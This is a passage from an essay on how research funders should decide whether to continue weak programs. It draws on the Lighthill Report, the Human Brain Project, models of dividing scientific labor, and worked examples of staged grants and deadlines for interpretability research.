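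Researchers still dispute what the gains mean. Egeland holds that they were in specialized abilities, not general intelligence, which would make them less damaging to the hereditarian side. Akbay judges that the whole twentieth-century psychometric study of intelligence was degenerate. A funder who dropped the environmental program in 1974 would have acted on a comparison that is still unsettled fifty years later.

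A review of artificial intelligence research in Britain had more immediate effects. The Science Research Council, which paid for most of this research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

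Much of Lighthill's method was sound. He compared the field's results with its members' earlier predictions and with what engineers had achieved by conventional means. An automatic landing system built with ordinary control technology had met regulators' requirement of a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. Meanwhile, speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, machine translation had cost enormous sums for little useful result, and the best chess programs played like good club amateurs. Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search as a problem gets larger. He thought programs succeeded only when people had built into them a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject.

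Lighthill therefore supported practical automation and computer models of the brain, and condemned the work between them, which he called building robots. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that this work had its own aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behavior. If so, Lighthill had judged it against the wrong purpose. McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many researchers but no specific papers, which made his claims harder to check.

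The survey contained no costed recommendations, but it led to a severe loss of confidence in the whole field, including the parts Lighthill had supported. Britain did not attempt another major program until after a review meeting in September 1982.

Neural networks later succeeded at many of the tasks on Lighthill's list. Researchers popularized a better way to train them in the 1980s, used them to read handwritten digits in the 1990s, and from 2012 combined them with large datasets and fast chips to overtake other methods of recognizing images and speech. Lighthill had seen some value in studying these networks, but as theories of the brain. He also correctly predicted that general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge would be unrealistic in the twentieth century.

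Nobody could have shown in 1972 that neural networks would work as well as they do now, because the data and computing power did not exist. But a reviewer could have seen that computers were improving quickly. Lighthill argued that more power would not help because the combinatorial explosion would cancel it out. His argument applied well to programs that search through possibilities but poorly to programs that learn from examples. Since his verdict depended on what computers could do, it should have included a date for reconsidering it.

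The Human Brain Project is an example of the opposite risk. In 2013 the European Commission awarded the neuroscientist Henry Markram $1.3 billion to build a simulation of the human brain (Theil, 2015, *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*). There was already reason to doubt that this was feasible, because researchers could not explain even a worm's behavior from its wiring map.

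More warnings followed within two years:

- In July 2014, an open letter attacking the project's science and organization quickly gathered more than 800 scientists' signatures. One complaint, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports, was that its leaders had cut cognitive and systems neuroscience.
- In March 2015, independent reviewers largely agreed with the critics and asked the project to divide the simulation into smaller parts, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). They also wanted clear and realistic goals, as The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* notes.
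- The same month, a mediation report found that the scientific goals were widening while European funding shrank, according to Research Professional News.

Genethique's *Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the project's board replaced its leadership and put cognitive neuroscience back at the center. According to *Troubled billion euro brain project secures another 3 years funding* (2015), the Commission committed in October to €89 million a year for three more years, after €54 million for the first 30 months. That is about four times as much per year. Some increase is normal after a preliminary phase, but this one followed a review that found the goals unclear. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, although it produced brain atlases and shared computing tools.

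The 800 signatures were weak evidence, since many signatories worked in fields that the project had cut or that competed with it for money. The changing goals were better evidence, because no result will count as a failure if a project can change its goals after each criticism. Before 2013, the Commission needed to name a result that would have reduced the second payment.

Mistakes like the Commission's are easier to notice than the opposite kind. A large project that disappoints leaves a record of budgets and reviews, but nobody can list the discoveries British researchers might have made between 1973 and 1982. Funders who learn only from visible failures will therefore tend to stop too many programs.

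### Why some people should stay on the weaker program

Musgrave's advice has some mathematical support. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide itself between two methods of solving a problem. He argued that the community may do best by dividing its effort, even though scientists who each picked the more promising method would all choose the same one. His models assume that adding people to a method eventually brings diminishing returns.

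To illustrate, suppose ten teams can choose between a strong program, A, and a weak one, B. With n teams on a program, its chance of success is:

- A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)
- B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

However many teams join, A's chance never exceeds 60% and B's never exceeds 30%. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − A's chance) × (1 − B's chance).

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one works |
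|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 66% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 3 | 7 | 67% |

The tenth team on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the first team on B adds about six points. Even putting most of the teams on B, the weaker program, is better than putting all of them on A.

Kitcher also argued that scientists who want credit may produce a good division of teams between programs without anyone planning it. Suppose the teams on a successful program share one unit of credit equally. With all ten teams on A, each can expect 0.06 units, and a team that moves to B alone can expect 0.15. Teams keep moving until seven are on A and three on B, which gives a 70% chance of success, close to the best possible. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argued that giving nearly all the credit to whoever succeeds first is a good way to encourage such a division.

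This works only if somebody funds the teams that move. If every foundation followed Lakatos's advice, nobody could work on B. A small foundation can drop a program without much harm if other funders support it, but a national research council that funds nearly all the work in a field should be slower to drop one.

The case for dividing funds is weaker when a program needs a minimum size to produce results. Genome-wide studies of depression found little until geneticists pooled their samples, so dividing the same money among many small studies would have produced little. The case is also weaker when both programs rely on the same doubtful assumption, because they will tend to fail together.

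Kevin Zollman found another reason for diversity in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). He simulated scientists who choose between two treatments, each using the one that seems better and sharing the results. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that shared fewer results, or whose members started with stronger opinions, took longer to agree but were more often right.

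Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they often do. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sharing less helps only when the problem is difficult, for instance when the two options are nearly equal. Zollman's result is therefore a reason to keep some independent teams, but a poor reason to restrict data sharing.

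### A small grant with a stopping rule

A funder can keep a weak program going cheaply by paying for one test and deciding beforehand how to act on the result. Suppose full funding costs $10 million and success would be worth $60 million to the funder. In a staged grant, the funder first pays $1 million for a test named in advance, then pays the remaining $9 million only if the program passes. Suppose also that a program that will recover passes 80% of the time, one that won't passes 10% of the time, and waiting for the test reduces the value of success by 10%, to $54 million.

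If the chance of recovery is 10%, the staged grant works out as follows:

1. The test costs $1 million whatever happens.
2. The program recovers and passes in 8% of cases (0.10 × 0.80). The funder then gains 54 − 9 = $45 million, which adds $3.6 million on average.
3. The program passes but does not recover in 9% of cases (0.90 × 0.10). The funder then loses another $9 million, which subtracts about $0.8 million on average.
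4. The average result is 3.6 − 0.8 − 1 = $1.8 million.

Full funding would lose $4 million on average (0.10 × 60 − 10), and no funding gives zero. The best choice changes with the chance of recovery:

| Chance of recovery | No funding | Staged | Full funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −1.2 | −8.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.8 | −4.0 |
| 30% | 0 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

(All results are in millions of dollars.) Nobody can estimate a program's chance of recovery precisely, but here the funder only has to decide whether it lies between about 5% and 35%, where the staged grant is best. That range gets narrower as waiting becomes more expensive:

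| Value lost by waiting | No funding is best | Staged grant is best | Full funding is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 5% | 5–44% | Above 44% |
| 10% | Below 5% | 5–35% | Above 35% |
| 50% | Below 11% | 11–19% | Above 19% |
| 70% | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% |

The result also depends on how good the test is. If programs that won't recover pass 60% of the time instead of 10%, the staged grant in the worked example loses $2.3 million on average. A vague prediction of the kind Meehl criticized would therefore be worse than no test. The staged grant also loses $0.9 million if the test is so small that only 20% of recovering programs pass. Early genome-wide studies of depression would have failed such a test.

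The funder also has to obey the stopping rule. A funder who pays the other $9 million whatever the result loses $4.6 million on average, which is worse than full funding from the start. Stopping is hard once people's jobs depend on the grant, so the funder should publish the rule and let someone outside the program judge whether it passed.

Stopping a program does not have to be permanent. Lakatos suggested "shelved" as an alternative to "eliminated". A funder that shelves a program can pay to preserve its data and software, and can write down what would justify another test, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of computing. Such a rule would have given British funders a reason to look at neural networks again before 1982. It also provides an inexpensive version of the appeal that Lakatos wanted.

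### When progress is too slow

A research program can make steady progress and still be too late for its purpose. This may happen to interpretability if people need it to check a particular generation of AI systems before anyone relies on them. Lakatos's criterion has no deadline, and Feyerabend complained that without one it gave no guidance. In a funding decision, the deadline is the date by which the funder needs the results.

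Suppose auditors must find at least 60% of the serious problems in a model. With current tools they find 30%, up from 20% a year ago. At that rate they will reach 60% in three years. If the models that need checking arrive in eighteen months, the auditors will find only about 45% of the problems by then. Such forecasts are rough, because progress can stall or jump, as it did in protein structure prediction. But a funder who looked only at the improvement from 20% to 30% would miss this shortfall.

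In the funding calculation, the chance of recovery then becomes the chance of being ready in time, and waiting becomes very expensive. If a delay would destroy 70% of the value, a small test followed by a large grant is never the best of the three choices. A funder can avoid the delay by starting at full speed and keeping the right to stop. Suppose $4 million of the $10 million has gone by the time the test result arrives, and the chance of being ready in time is 20%. Full funding without a stopping rule gains $2 million on average (0.20 × 60 − 10). With the stopping rule, the average result is:

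−4 + 0.20 × 0.80 × (60 − 6) − 0.80 × 0.10 × 6 = about $4.2 million

The funder risks more money before the test than in a staged grant, but loses no time.

Extra money may not speed the work up enough, since new researchers need training and some experiments depend on models that don't exist yet. The funder can then narrow the goal to something achievable by the deadline, such as detecting one kind of deception, much as Anthropic's team has turned to work that could help within 6 to 18 months. It can also pay for simpler methods, such as testing behavior or training classifiers on a model's activations, even if they offer less understanding. If none of these options would be good enough in time, keeping the standard means delaying the use of the models. A research funder usually can't decide that, but it can give the people who do an honest estimate of when the tools will be ready.

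A slow program may still deserve money, because later systems will need checking too. The funder should then judge it against a later date and not count it among the safeguards for current models. For example, if interpretability missed Amodei's 2027 target but its tools kept improving, the program would still be progressing, but anyone who had relied on that date would need another safeguard.
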